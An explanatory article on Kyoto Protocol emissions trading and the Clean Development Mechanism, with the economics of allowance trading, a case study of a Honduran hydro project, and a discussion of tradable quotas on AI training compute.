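# Emissions trading and the Clean Development Mechanism as a model for tradable compute quotas

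## What are emissions trading, the Clean Development Mechanism and compute quotas?

Governments use emissions trading to limit pollution by capping total emissions, dividing the total into allowances and letting the holders buy and sell them. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, applied the idea to whole states. It also created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), through which states with emission targets could buy credits from projects in developing countries that had no targets. Some people who work on AI policy have since asked whether states could limit and trade the computation used to train AI models in a similar way.

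### Kyoto's targets

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. Its parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), had only asked industrialised states to adopt climate policies and report on them. The Protocol added binding emissions targets. According to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, an overview from the treaty's secretariat, 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union took on targets for the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. Together the targets came to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

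The individual targets varied a good deal. An annex to the treaty text from the United Nations (1997) gives each state a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The figure is 92 for the European Union, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland, so a few of the "reduction" targets left room for growth. The United States appears with 93 but never ratified the treaty. A short formula turns the percentage into tonnes:

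$$\text{assigned amount} = \text{target percentage} \times \text{base-year emissions} \times 5$$

A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent of that level could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the five years, divided among the years however it chose. These are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale according to how strongly they warm the atmosphere. Scoop's *The Kyoto Protocol’s Clean Development Mechanism takes off* describes a Brazilian landfill project whose developers expected to cut methane emissions by about 31,000 tonnes a year, which counted as 670,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

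Developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, had no targets. According to the UNFCCC, this was because developed countries were largely responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere and should carry the heavier burden. A power station in India could therefore double its emissions without putting any country over its limit, and cutting them would not help any country meet its target unless the treaty provided a way to count the cut.

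### Three ways to meet a target abroad

The treaty required states to meet their targets mainly through cuts at home, and offered three mechanisms to supplement them. The argument for the mechanisms was that emissions should be cut wherever doing so costs least.

Article 17 let states with targets trade directly with one another. Each state's assigned amount was divided into assigned amount units (AAUs) of one tonne each. The Swedish Energy Agency's *International emissions trading* explains that states with AAUs to spare could sell them to states that were short. The buyer added the units to its assigned amount and the seller subtracted them. Negotiators worried that a government might sell too many and then miss its own target. Each state therefore had to keep a reserve of units in its national registry, normally 90 per cent of its assigned amount, as the UNFCCC's *International Emissions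 Trading* explains. A state that emitted less than its assigned amount could also ask to carry the difference into a later period, which economists call banking.

Under Joint Implementation (JI), set out in Article 6, a state or company paid for a project, such as a cleaner boiler, in another state that also had a target, and received credits for the reduction. Carbon Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits* calls JI similar to the CDM except for where the projects were located. The location has a large effect on the accounts, because a JI host state had to subtract every credit it passed on from its own assigned amount.

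The CDM, under Article 12, covered projects in countries without targets. Its credits, called certified emission reductions (CERs), were also worth one tonne each. The buyer added CERs to its assigned amount, but the host country subtracted nothing because it had no assigned amount.

| Mechanism | Seller or host | Unit | Buyer's limit | Seller's or host's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions trading (Article 17) | State with a target | AAU | Rises by one tonne | Falls by one tonne |
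| Joint Implementation (Article 6) | State with a target | Emission reduction unit | Rises by one tonne | Falls by one tonne |
| Clean Development Mechanism (Article 12) | Country without a target | CER | Rises by one tonne | None exists |

Article 12 relied on a test in place of the missing subtraction. Reductions had to be "real, measurable, and long-term", and additional to any that would have occurred without the project. The second condition, called additionality, means in practice that the reduction would not have happened without the revenue from credits. JI projects also faced an additionality test, but less depended on it. Private auditors applied the test to each project, under an Executive Board that answered to the treaty's member states.

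### How a CDM project earned its credits

La Esperanza, a small hydroelectric plant in Honduras, was one of the first two projects to receive CERs. An older plant on the site had stopped running in 1969. *Análisis del proyecto hidroeléctrico La Esperanza (Honduras)*, an assessment by Spain's environment ministry (MITECO), describes a plan by a Honduran company, Consorcio de Inversiones, to build three small powerhouses along the river, with a total capacity of 12.77 megawatts, and sell the electricity to the national utility under a 15-year contract. The company's partner was a World Bank carbon fund, which pooled money from eight governments and 16 companies, according to Water Power Magazine.

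UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle* lists seven steps for earning credits. Developers first wrote a design document, which had to include a baseline, the estimated level of emissions without the project. They could choose a baseline method from a list approved by the Executive Board. La Esperanza used the method for small renewable plants on an electricity grid. Each unit of electricity from the dam replaces a unit that the grid would otherwise have generated, mostly from diesel in Honduras. The reduction is therefore the electricity delivered multiplied by the emissions per unit of the power replaced. The developer forecast a reduction of 37,031 tonnes a year. The governments involved then had to approve the project in writing, and Honduras also had to state that the project contributed to sustainable development.

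The next step was validation, in which an accredited private auditor checks the design document against the rules. The document is also posted online for public comment at this stage, according to UNFCCC's *CDM Project Activity Cycle*. In August 2004 International Rivers, a group that campaigns on dams, sent a letter of objection to La Esperanza's auditor, Det Norske Veritas (DNV). The developer had argued that investors, technology and local practice were all barriers to small private hydropower in Honduras. International Rivers replied that seven other small plants had recently opened or entered construction there, and that the first phase of La Esperanza, two powerhouses of 485 and 785 kilowatts, was already complete without carbon finance. The credits might have been "icing on the cake" for investors, the group argued, but the dam did not need them. It also disputed the baseline. The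 developer had calculated that 95 per cent of the new capacity the dam would displace burned heavy fuel oil, but Honduras's expansion plan included 200 megawatts of gas.

None of this proves that the project would have gone ahead without carbon credits. A company can start building because it expects to receive credits later, and the developer said it had sought carbon finance before it closed the funding for phase 1. But the Executive Board raised the same objection about phase 1 when it reviewed the request for registration. In the CDM Executive Board's *Review Conclusion*, the Board accepted the large second phase as additional but asked for more evidence on the first, because being part of the same scheme as phase 2 was not sufficient evidence. It also told DNV to delete the disclaimers from its validation report. The developer and DNV had until 31 May 2005 to resubmit, and the Board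 registered the project on 19 August 2005.

After registration the developer monitors the plant's output, an auditor verifies the figures, and the Board issues the CERs. The issuance record, UNFCCC's *La Esperanza Hydroelectric Project*, lists 2,210 CERs with individual serial numbers for the period from June 2003 to May 2005. That whole period fell before the project's registration, but the treaty allowed credits for reductions from as early as 2000. The total is far below the forecast of 37,031 tonnes a year. Construction of phase 2 began only in June 2003, so most of these credits probably came from the two small powerhouses of phase 1, the part whose additionality was in doubt. A press release, UNFCCC's *First emission credits issued under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), announced them on 20 October 2005, along with 7,304 for a second Honduran dam. By then the CDM had 26 registered projects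 and about 300 more awaiting validation.

Monitoring tied the number of credits to the electricity the dam generated. For the project's second seven-year crediting period, from June 2010 to May 2017, UNFCCC's *La Esperanza Hydroelectric Project* records a forecast of 35,992 tonnes a year. The developer requested 159,130 CERs for those seven years, about 63 per cent of what the forecast implied. But monitoring could not measure what Honduras would have built or burned without the CDM, so the auditors had to rely on the argument in the design document for that part of the calculation.

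### A fixed total and an estimated one

Kyoto thus combined two designs. Trading in AAUs is cap-and-trade, in which states fix a total and then trade parts of it. The CDM is a baseline-and-credit system. It issues credits for cutting emissions below an estimated baseline and has no fixed total.

A little algebra shows how much hangs on the difference. Let $A$ be the sum of all the assigned amounts. When one state sells a unit to another, the first state's limit falls by one and the second's rises by one, so the sum is still $A$ however often they trade. Now add the CDM. Let $H$ be what the countries without targets would have emitted if the CDM did not exist, $R$ the reductions that CDM projects really cause, and $C$ the number of CERs that the Board issues. The states with targets may now emit $A + C$, and the countries without targets emit $H - R$. If the buyers use every unit they hold,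 world emissions are

$$A + H + (C - R).$$

If the CDM issues one credit for each tonne actually saved, the last term is zero and the CDM only changes where the cuts take place. If it issues more credits than that, the world emits more than it would have without the CDM. $C$ is easy to know because every CER has a serial number, but nobody can observe $R$, since it depends on the counterfactual quantity $H$.

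Suppose a dam delivers 10,000 megawatt-hours in a year and, under its baseline, the grid would have emitted 0.7 tonnes for each. The dam earns 7,000 CERs. If the displaced power would really have emitted 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 2,000 of those credits represent no reduction in emissions. If someone would have built the dam anyway, none of the 7,000 represents a reduction. In either case, the buyer can still use all 7,000 to cover its own emissions.

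The incentives differ too. A government that sells an AAU has one fewer for itself, so it has a reason to be careful. In a CDM deal, the developer earns more from a generous baseline and the buyer gets credits that count in full, so neither has much reason to object. JI falls in between, because the host state gives up one of its own units for each inflated credit, though this matters little to a host with more units than it could ever use. Cap-and-trade has this weakness as well, because it guarantees only the total that the states agreed, which may be loose.

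### Training compute and compute quotas

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters, over and over, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind that computers store with a decimal point. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations that a chip performs each second.)

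A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustained $10^{15}$ operations a second would finish the training in about a week.

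Developers have made their models more capable in large part by using more compute for training. People who want to limit that compute fear that further increases could lead to dangerous models, such as ones that help attackers build weapons or break into computer systems, or ones that their operators can no longer control. A cap is meant to slow the growth in capability. Supporters want it to be international because a state that restrained only its own developers would lose ground to rivals, and training would move abroad. Climate policy has the same structure, since each state bears the burden of its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone. Other people doubt the danger, or doubt that compute is the right thing to measure.

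Under a system modelled on Kyoto, a treaty would fix a total for training compute in some period and give each state a compute quota, divided into tradable compute allowances. A frontier state, one that hosts developers of the most capable models, might value extra training very highly, while another state might have little use for its quota and prefer the money. Suppose the total is $10^{27}$ FLOP a year and two states hold half each. If the second state sells allowances for $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to the first, the first may use $7 \times 10^{26}$ and the second $3 \times 10^{26}$. The total stays the same, and both governments prefer the result to the original split, since otherwise they would not have traded.

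No such market exists, because no treaty caps training compute and no state has a compute quota to sell. Kyoto's mechanisms produced registries, audits and two decades of data on how governments and companies behaved under them, whereas the case for compute allowances so far rests on reasoning. The example above also covers only cap-and-trade. A scheme like the Clean Development Mechanism would instead pay a state without a quota for training it chose to forgo. It would need a baseline estimate of how much that state's developers would otherwise have trained.

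## Why does trading make a limit cheaper, and who ends up paying?

Trading makes a limit cheaper when the states under it have different marginal abatement costs, meaning the cost of cutting one more tonne of emissions. This cost rises as a state cuts more, because companies and governments use their cheapest options first. Suppose the last tonne that State A cuts costs 80 dollars and the last tonne that State B cuts costs 20. If A cuts one tonne less and B cuts one tonne more, total emissions stay the same and the two states together save 60 dollars. Both are better off if A pays B between 20 and 80 dollars for the extra tonne. Each further trade saves less, because B has to make more expensive cuts and A has already dropped its most expensive ones. The saving reaches zero when the two marginal costs are equal, so a limit costs least when every state under it has the same marginal cost.

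### A worked example

Let A's marginal abatement cost be $2q$ dollars per tonne and B's $0.5q$, where $q$ is the state's cut in millions of tonnes. The total cost of cutting $q$ million tonnes is then $q^2$ million dollars for A and $0.25q^2$ million for B. Each state must cut 40 million tonnes. Without trade, A spends 1,600 million dollars and B spends 400 million, for a total of 2,000 million.

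With trade, the two states still have to cut 80 million tonnes between them, but they trade until their marginal costs are equal:

$$2q_A = 0.5q_B, \qquad q_A + q_B = 80$$

In the solution, A cuts 16 million tonnes, B cuts 64 million, and the price is 32 dollars per tonne. A's cuts cost 256 million dollars and B's cost 1,024 million, so the total falls to 1,280 million.

A is now 24 million tonnes short of its target, so it buys 24 million allowances from B for 768 million dollars. In total, A pays 1,024 million, which is 576 million less than before. B spends 1,024 million on its cuts and receives 768 million, so its net cost is 256 million, which is 144 million less than before. A saves four times as much as B because the price of 32 dollars is 48 below A's old marginal cost and only 12 above B's.

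### The first allocation and who pays

The Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market of this kind in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). A government board would decide how much waste a body of water could take, issue rights for that amount and let polluters trade them. The board would not need to know each factory's cleanup costs, because each factory would compare its own costs with the market price. In *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972), David Montgomery formally proved that a competitive market can reach the cheapest pattern of cuts no matter how the government first hands out the rights.

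The initial allocation decides which state pays, but the cuts take place in the same factories and power stations, and the total cost stays the same. Suppose negotiators make A responsible for all 80 million tonnes. A still cuts only 16 million and buys the other 64 million from B, so A's bill rises to 2,304 million dollars and B makes a profit of 1,024 million. If negotiators instead ask A to cut 10 million and B to cut 70 million, A still cuts 16 million and sells the spare 6 million to B. A then pays 64 million dollars and B pays 1,216 million. The total is 1,280 million in both cases. Negotiators can therefore give a reluctant state a generous allocation without making the limit more expensive overall.

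The result depends on a competitive market. If B is the only seller and knows it, B gains most by selling 13.3 million allowances instead of 24 million, which raises the price to 53 dollars. B's gain grows from 144 million dollars to 400 million, A's falls from 576 million to 178 million, and the total cost rises to 1,422 million. Trading must also be cheap. A fee of 10 dollars per allowance, for lawyers and auditors, would cut trade from 24 million allowances to 20 million, and a fee of 60 dollars would end it.

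Someone also has to enforce the limit. Without penalties, a state has no reason to buy allowances when it exceeds its limit, and it can sell allowances it needs for its own emissions. The Kyoto Protocol as adopted in 1997 contained no sanctions for non-compliance, unlike the Montreal Protocol on ozone, as Weyant and Hill (1999) noted in *Introduction and Overview*, the opening paper of an *Energy Journal* special issue on the cost of Kyoto.

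Finally, a tonne must do the same harm wherever it comes from. Carbon dioxide meets this condition well because it mixes throughout the atmosphere. The harm from waste in a river depends on where it enters, so Montgomery proposed a separate set of licences for each place the pollution reaches. It is much less clear whether a unit of training compute does the same harm whoever uses it.

### What the models predicted

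Before Kyoto took effect, economists tried to estimate the marginal costs of real states. The special issue brought together 13 modelling teams, half of them based outside the United States, under Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Each team ran the same scenarios for 2010. In one, every region met its target alone; in another, only states with targets traded; in a third, the whole world traded. *International Emissions Quota Trading Regimes*, from the third assessment by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), collected the results. The table gives results from six of the models, in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon produces 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price per tonne of carbon dioxide is a little over a quarter of each figure.

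| Model | US alone | Western Europe alone | Japan alone | Price if states with targets trade | Price if all states trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 153 | 198 | 234 | 65 | 38 |
| MERGE3 | 264 | 218 | 500 | 135 | 86 |
| Oxford | 410 | 966 | 1,074 | 224 | 123 |
| RICE | 132 | 159 | 251 | 62 | 18 |
| SGM | 188 | 407 | 357 | 84 | 22 |
| WorldScan | 85 | 20 | 122 | 20 | 5 |

The models agree that trade lowers the cost of meeting the targets. Trade among states with targets roughly halves the necessary carbon price, and worldwide trade lowers it further. Trade also reduces the estimated loss of output. In MERGE3, for example, the United States loses 1.06 per cent of its gross domestic product in 2010 if it acts alone, 0.51 per cent if states with targets trade, and 0.20 per cent if all states trade. The models disagree widely about how much the targets cost, and the Oxford estimate for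 Western Europe is almost fifty times the WorldScan estimate. Weyant and Hill traced such differences to how fast each team expected emissions to grow without a treaty and how quickly it thought companies could replace equipment and switch fuels.

Trade also narrows the range of cost estimates. Across all the models the IPCC listed, Japan's marginal cost runs from 97 to 1,074 dollars without trade, while the worldwide trading price runs from 5 to 123 dollars. An error about one country's costs matters less when that country can buy from many others, so trade works partly as insurance for a government that does not know how expensive its target will be.

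In *Analysis of Post-Kyoto CO2 Emissions Trading Using Marginal Abatement Curves* (1998), Ellerman and Decaux examined in more detail who would pay. They used a model of the world economy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate a cost curve for each of twelve regions, then extended the two-state calculation to all twelve. The table gives their results for 2010, with marginal costs in 1985 dollars per ton of carbon and the other columns in billions of 1985 dollars. A negative number is a profit.

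| Region | Marginal cost without trade | Cost without trade | Cost if states with targets trade | Cost if all states trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 186 | 38 | 35 | 11 |
| Japan | 584 | 34 | 15 | 3 |
| Western Europe | 273 | 30 | 23 | 6 |
| Other rich states | 233 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 116 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Former Soviet Union | 0 | 0 | −34 | −4 |
| Developing countries | no target | 0 | 0 | −10 |
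| World | | 120 | 54 | 11 |

When only states with targets trade, the price settles at 127 dollars. Japan, whose own marginal cost is furthest above that price, buys two-thirds of its required reduction and saves 19 billion dollars. The United States saves only 3 billion. The former Soviet Union makes almost all the sales and earns 34 billion. When trade is worldwide, the price drops to 24 dollars, and the former Soviet Union loses most of its profit to cheaper sellers, above all China. It is the only region that does worse when more countries join the market, so it had a financial reason to oppose a large role for developing countries.

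Part of the predicted saving came from a looser limit. The former Soviet Union's economy had shrunk, and its target exceeded its projected emissions by 111 million tons of carbon. A buyer of these surplus allowances can emit more without anyone else having to cut emissions. Ellerman and Decaux estimated that trade among states with targets would reduce the cost from 120 billion dollars to 54 billion with the surplus, or to 69 billion without it. About 51 billion of the 66 billion dollars saved therefore came from moving cuts to cheaper places, and the remaining 15 billion came from making fewer cuts.

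World emissions rose by somewhat less than the surplus. When only some states have to cut emissions, heavy industry tends to grow in the others, which economists call leakage. Trade reduces leakage by lowering the carbon price in the states with targets. In the model, the surplus added 111 million tons, but leakage fell by 27 million, for a net increase of 84 million.

The figures for worldwide trade are the least realistic. Weyant and Hill reported that nearly all the teams were uncomfortable with this scenario and ran it only as a benchmark. It assumed that developing countries would accept limits equal to their expected emissions and then sell whatever they cut below that. The CDM had no such limits. Weyant and Hill thought worldwide trading would probably need them, because without targets the accounting becomes "almost impossible". Ellerman and Decaux expected CDM credits to be costly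 to produce because additionality is difficult to prove. They calculated that if only a quarter of the potential reductions reached the market, the price would rise from $24 to $94 and the world's total bill from $11 billion to $44 billion. Sellers would earn more than in an efficient market, because the higher price would more than make up for the lost sales.

Sellers could also create a shortage deliberately. If trading were limited to states with targets, collusion among the former Soviet states would raise the price only from 127 to 142 dollars, because buyers would respond by cutting more at home. In a worldwide market, if those states colluded with the developing countries, the price would rise from 24 to 108 dollars and the buying states' gains would fall from 94 billion to 34 billion dollars. Some European ministers wanted to cap purchases so that rich states would make most of their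 cuts at home. If each state could buy only a third of its required reduction, the worldwide price would fall to 6 dollars, sellers would earn almost nothing and the total cost would nearly quadruple.

All these numbers are forecasts made on the assumption that the United States would take part. Ellerman and Decaux expected it to buy almost a third of the allowances traded among states with targets, but it never ratified the treaty. The forecasts are good evidence that marginal costs differed greatly between states, but not evidence of whether governments would trade as they do in the models.

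### Would states choose looser targets?

The discussion so far has assumed fixed targets, but no authority above states hands out allowances, so each government can set its own target. Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, asked what happens when governments do this knowing that they will be able to trade. He found that a state that worries about the climate will usually choose fewer allowances if it can trade, because it can meet a strict target cheaply by buying allowances abroad. A state that worries less may choose more allowances, because it can sell them. The second effect can be larger, in which case trading raises total emissions.

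*International emissions trading in a non-cooperative equilibrium* (Holtsmark and Sommervoll, 2008) solves a model in which each state places a fixed value on every tonne cut anywhere in the world. Without trade, each state cuts until its marginal cost equals that value. If state A values a tonne at 80 dollars and state B at 20, each cuts 40 million tonnes, as in the original example. With trade, the price settles at the average of the two values, 50 dollars.

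B stops where it does because selling one more allowance would gain it nothing. B would earn 50 dollars from the sale but suffer 20 dollars of harm from the extra tonne. It would also lose 30 dollars of revenue on the 75 million allowances it is already selling, because each extra million allowances lowers the price by 0.4 dollars. The table compares this case with one where the values are the other way round. All quantities are in millions of tonnes.

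| | A values a tonne at 80, B at 20 | A values a tonne at 20, B at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets without trade | A cuts 40, B cuts 40 | A cuts 10, B cuts 160 |
| Targets with trade | A cuts 100, B cuts 25 | A gets a surplus of 50, B cuts 175 |
| Total cut without trade | 80 | 170 |
| Total cut with trade | 125 | 125 |

When A, the state with expensive cuts, is also the one that cares, trade increases the total cut by more than half. A adopts a much stricter target because B can make most of the cuts. When B cares more, trade reduces the total cut by 45 million tonnes. A no longer sets itself a real target. It issues 50 million more allowances than it would need to cover its emissions with no limit, and sells these along with the allowances its own cuts free up. B is worse off than without trade, so it would have good reason to refuse. Helm made the related point that requiring unanimous consent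 may block a trading system.

Holtsmark and Sommervoll argued that the harmful case is the normal one. A large country places a higher total value on each tonne cut because it has more people to protect, and its costs rise more slowly because it has more places to find cheap cuts. Small countries value each tonne less and their costs rise faster, so they will inflate their targets at the large countries' expense.

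A government's concern about climate policy matters as well as its country's size. China is large and could cut emissions cheaply, but its government may have cared less about climate policy than Europe's did. In *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2009, Carbone, Helm and Rutherford built this difference into a model of the world economy in 2015. They inferred from each region's stance in negotiations how much it would pay to avoid a ton of carbon: 300 dollars for Western Europe, 150 for the United States and Japan, 50 for the former Soviet Union and nothing for China. In the model, governments chose their own allowances and decided whether to join a proposed trading group.

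Some groups raised emissions, but the best achieved almost twice the reduction that the same governments would make without trade, and more than half of what full cooperation would achieve. The most successful groups paired Europe with China. China had no climate motive to cut in this model, but it limited its allowances to keep their price up. Small groups often did better than large ones because several competing sellers would each issue more allowances.

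The disagreement thus depends on whether the states that care most about emissions also face the highest costs of cutting them. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that there are no accepted estimates of what each region would pay, and presented their simulations as thought experiments. Their conclusions held under other values as long as the regions differed enough. But some earlier studies give China a high value because farming makes up so much of its economy. If they are right, China would make its cheap cuts for its own benefit and trade little.

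Other models reach different conclusions about how trade affects emissions. *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes* (Godal and Holtsmark) finds that when states set their quotas strategically, trade mostly moves income between them and leaves emissions at the same inefficient level as before. *The dynamics of linking permit markets* (Holtsmark and Midttømme, 2015) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, when one state issues fewer allowances today, investment in green energy rises, and other states respond by issuing fewer allowances later.

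Kyoto's governments negotiated their targets together, whereas in these models each government sets its own. Negotiating let them resist each other's inflated targets, but they could not impose a strict target on a government that could refuse to sign. Governments negotiating compute quotas would be in the same position. A state that planned to sell its quota would want a large one, and granting it might loosen the overall limit.

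### A limit or a price?

A tax would also equalise marginal costs. If A and B each charged 32 dollars per tonne, A would cut 16 million tonnes and B 64 million, as they do with trade. If governments misjudge the costs of cutting, a cap still fixes emissions but the price differs from what they expected, while a tax fixes the price and emissions differ instead. Martin Weitzman compared these two errors in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

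Suppose cuts cost 8 dollars per tonne more than expected everywhere. A cap still delivers the full 80 million tonnes, but the last tonne now costs 40 dollars instead of 32. With a tax of 32 dollars, companies stop at 60 million tonnes. If every tonne does 32 dollars of harm, the tax leads to the right amount of cuts, and the extra 20 million tonnes cut under the cap cost 80 million dollars more than the harm they prevent. Now suppose instead that the harm per tonne rises steeply, by 2 dollars for each million tonnes that the states fail to cut. The best cut is then about 77 million tonnes. The cap overshoots this slightly, at a loss of 13 million dollars, while the tax falls far short, at a loss of 333 million.

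Weitzman's formula covers the cases in between. Let $c$ be the slope of marginal cost, $b$ the rate at which the benefit of one more tonne falls as cuts increase, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the error about costs. The expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}.$$

A cap is better when $b$ is greater than $c$, that is, when the harm from missing the target grows faster than the cost of meeting it. Many economists have used this comparison to argue for carbon taxes, because warming depends on the total stock of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. One year's emissions change that stock very little, so the harm per tonne is nearly constant within a year. The case for a cap is stronger if a little more warming could set off a sudden and severe change.

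The same reasoning applies to training compute. If danger rises sharply beyond some level of compute, there is reason to prefer a fixed limit, even at the risk of setting it too tight. There is more reason to prefer a tax if risk grows slowly and steadily with compute, because a mistaken cap could block a lot of valuable training for little extra safety.

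## Did high-cost states buy cheaper reductions under Kyoto?

A few did, Japan above all, but most states with targets never needed to buy anything. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) compares final emissions data with the targets of the 36 states that took part in the whole first period, 2008 to 2012. Only nine emitted more than their assigned amounts: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the yearly emissions under the cap. All nine used the trading mechanisms to cover it, so every state complied.

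The other 27 states had more units than they needed. The whole group emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than its targets allowed, and Shishlov and colleagues estimate the surplus allowances of the former communist states at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The CDM supplied credits for about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, so the group would have met its combined target without those credits.

Credits nevertheless sold in large numbers. Most buyers were European companies, which bought credits because they cost less than the allowances the companies would otherwise have used.

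### What the CDM sold

By August 2026 the CDM's Executive Board had registered 7,817 projects and 350 programmes, which each bundle many small activities, such as handing out efficient stoves. According to UNFCCC's *Clean Development Mechanism (CDM)*, the Board had issued 2.47 billion CERs, with 2.39 billion going to projects and 75 million to programmes. In 2025 UNFCCC counted 3,740 projects and programmes that had ever received credits, fewer than half of those registered.

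By May 2013, four countries had earned about 90 per cent of the CDM's certified emission reductions (CERs): China 61.7 per cent, India 13.5, South Korea 8.3 and Brazil 6.4 (Stephan, Bellassen and Alberola, 2014, *Use of Kyoto credits by European industrial installations*). The same four still led at the end of 2023, according to UNFCCC's *Distribution of CERs issued by Host Party*.

Credits were just as concentrated by type of project. Morel and Shishlov (2014), in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that about 55 per cent of the CERs issued by January 2014 came from factories that destroyed two industrial gases, HFC-23 and nitrous oxide. The ten largest CDM projects were all of this kind and earned 45 per cent of the credits. HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, warms the atmosphere about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned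 about 12,000 credits for each tonne it burned. The chemical company DuPont estimated the cost of burning it at 0.15 euros per credit.

Developers turned to renewable energy once most of the factories had joined, and later to energy efficiency. Wind power accounted for only 3 per cent of the combined supply from the CDM and Joint Implementation (JI) between 2008 and 2012, compared with 19 per cent for hydropower. Investors looked for the cheapest reductions first, as trading theory predicts, but this does not show whether all the credits represented real reductions.

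### Why European companies bought credits

In 2005 the European Union started the EU Emissions Trading System, a cap-and-trade system for about 11,000 power stations, factories and other installations. Each year an installation has to surrender one European allowance for every tonne it emitted. Between 2008 and 2012 it could hand in Kyoto credits for part of the total instead. Stephan and colleagues counted 1,059 million credits used this way, 675 million CERs and 383 million from JI. That was a little over half the credits the two mechanisms had produced.

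An installation could gain from buying credits even if it already had enough allowances. Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes and has 100 free allowances. Allowances sell for 14 euros and credits for 11. The factory buys 13 credits for 143 euros, surrenders them with 87 of its allowances, and sells the other 13 allowances for 182 euros. It makes 39 euros without changing its emissions.

The credit system worked well as a market. Installations responsible for 90 per cent of the emissions in the system used credits, including many that had more allowances than they needed. Companies chose credits almost entirely on price. Power companies did not favour credits from renewable energy, and cement makers did not favour credits from cement works. A credit took seven months on average to move from the producer's account to the company that used it.

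Stephan and colleagues estimated that companies saved between 4 and 20 billion euros over the five years. Credits usually sold for at most 4 euros less than allowances, a saving of about 4 billion euros on a billion credits. The upper estimate must include another saving, most likely that companies paid less for allowances because they had a billion extra units to use.

These purchases also counted towards governments' Kyoto targets, because a government could use the credits its companies surrendered. But according to Morel and Shishlov, the 15 countries that shared the European Union's joint Kyoto target would have met it without trading any units. Credits from the CDM and JI made up about 6 per cent of the units used in those countries' final accounts.

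Linking company trading to national targets could leave a government short of units. Suppose a country has 100 units and gives 50 to its companies as allowances. The companies emit 40 tonnes and sell their 10 spare allowances abroad, while homes and transport emit 60 tonnes. The country has emitted 100 tonnes but has only 90 units left, so the government has to buy 10 with taxpayers' money, while the companies keep the money from their sale.

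### One main customer and a price collapse

Companies, governments and traders in Europe, including Switzerland, held about 80 per cent of all transferred credits at the start of 2013. Demand therefore depended on how many credits the European Union would accept.

Each government had capped the credits its installations could use at a percentage of their free allowances, from zero in Estonia (until 2011) to 20 per cent in Germany and Spain. These caps allowed about 1,400 million credits between 2008 and 2012, or 280 million a year. In 2009 the Union decided to let in only about 250 million more from 2013 to 2020, or roughly 31 million a year. The Copenhagen climate conference, also in 2009, failed to produce a new treaty that might have brought in other buyers. Supply kept growing anyway, because developers had planned their projects around the earlier demand and a project could take three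 years to deliver its first credits.

Stephan and colleagues drew up the balance as of 1 May 2013:

| | Million credits |
|---|---|
| Issued by the CDM and JI | about 2,000 |
| Used by European installations | 1,059 |
| Held by other buyers | about 360 |
| Left over | about 560 |

Under the rules, European installations could still use another 590 million credits by 2020. But most had already bought or contracted for their full share by mid-2012, and any credit beyond that share was worth almost nothing to them.

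CERs sold for more than 20 euros in mid-2008. The price held at about 8 euros during the 2009 recession because traders believed that China would enforce a minimum price on credits from its projects. It collapsed in the second half of 2012, when Russia and Ukraine were issuing JI credits in large numbers. They issued just over 500 million between March 2012 and March 2013, about four times as many as in the previous three years. By 2014 a CER or JI credit cost about ten US cents. Banks had begun to leave the business before the collapse. By May 2012 Barclays, Citigroup and EcoSecurities, a project developer for which JP Morgan had paid 123 million pounds in 2009, were all cutting back their carbon trading.

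The Union also tightened its quality rules for credits. From 1 May 2013 installations could no longer use credits from destroying HFC-23, or from destroying nitrous oxide at plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Credits from projects registered after 2012 counted only if the project was in one of the 48 least developed countries or in a country that had a special agreement with the Union. The European Commission wanted to end windfall profits at the gas projects and move investment towards poorer countries. Companies responded by using up their gas credits before the ban took effect. After that they could use few more credits from any source, so the preference for poorer countries had little effect.

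Sellers of allowances did much worse than economists had forecast. Ellerman and Decaux had expected the former Soviet Union to earn 34 billion dollars a year from trade among states with targets. All the Eastern European states together exported a net 800 million AAUs and 630 million JI credits, and Morel and Shishlov put the revenue at "a few billion euros" for the whole period. The United States, the largest expected buyer, had stayed out, and most of the remaining states had no shortage of allowances.

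### The governments that bought

Japan had the highest marginal abatement cost of any region in most models, and it behaved most like the high-cost buyer in them. The government expected a shortage and bought steadily throughout the period. By the end of 2013 Japan held 150 million CERs and 22 million JI credits, and had also bought 226 million AAUs, many from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia.

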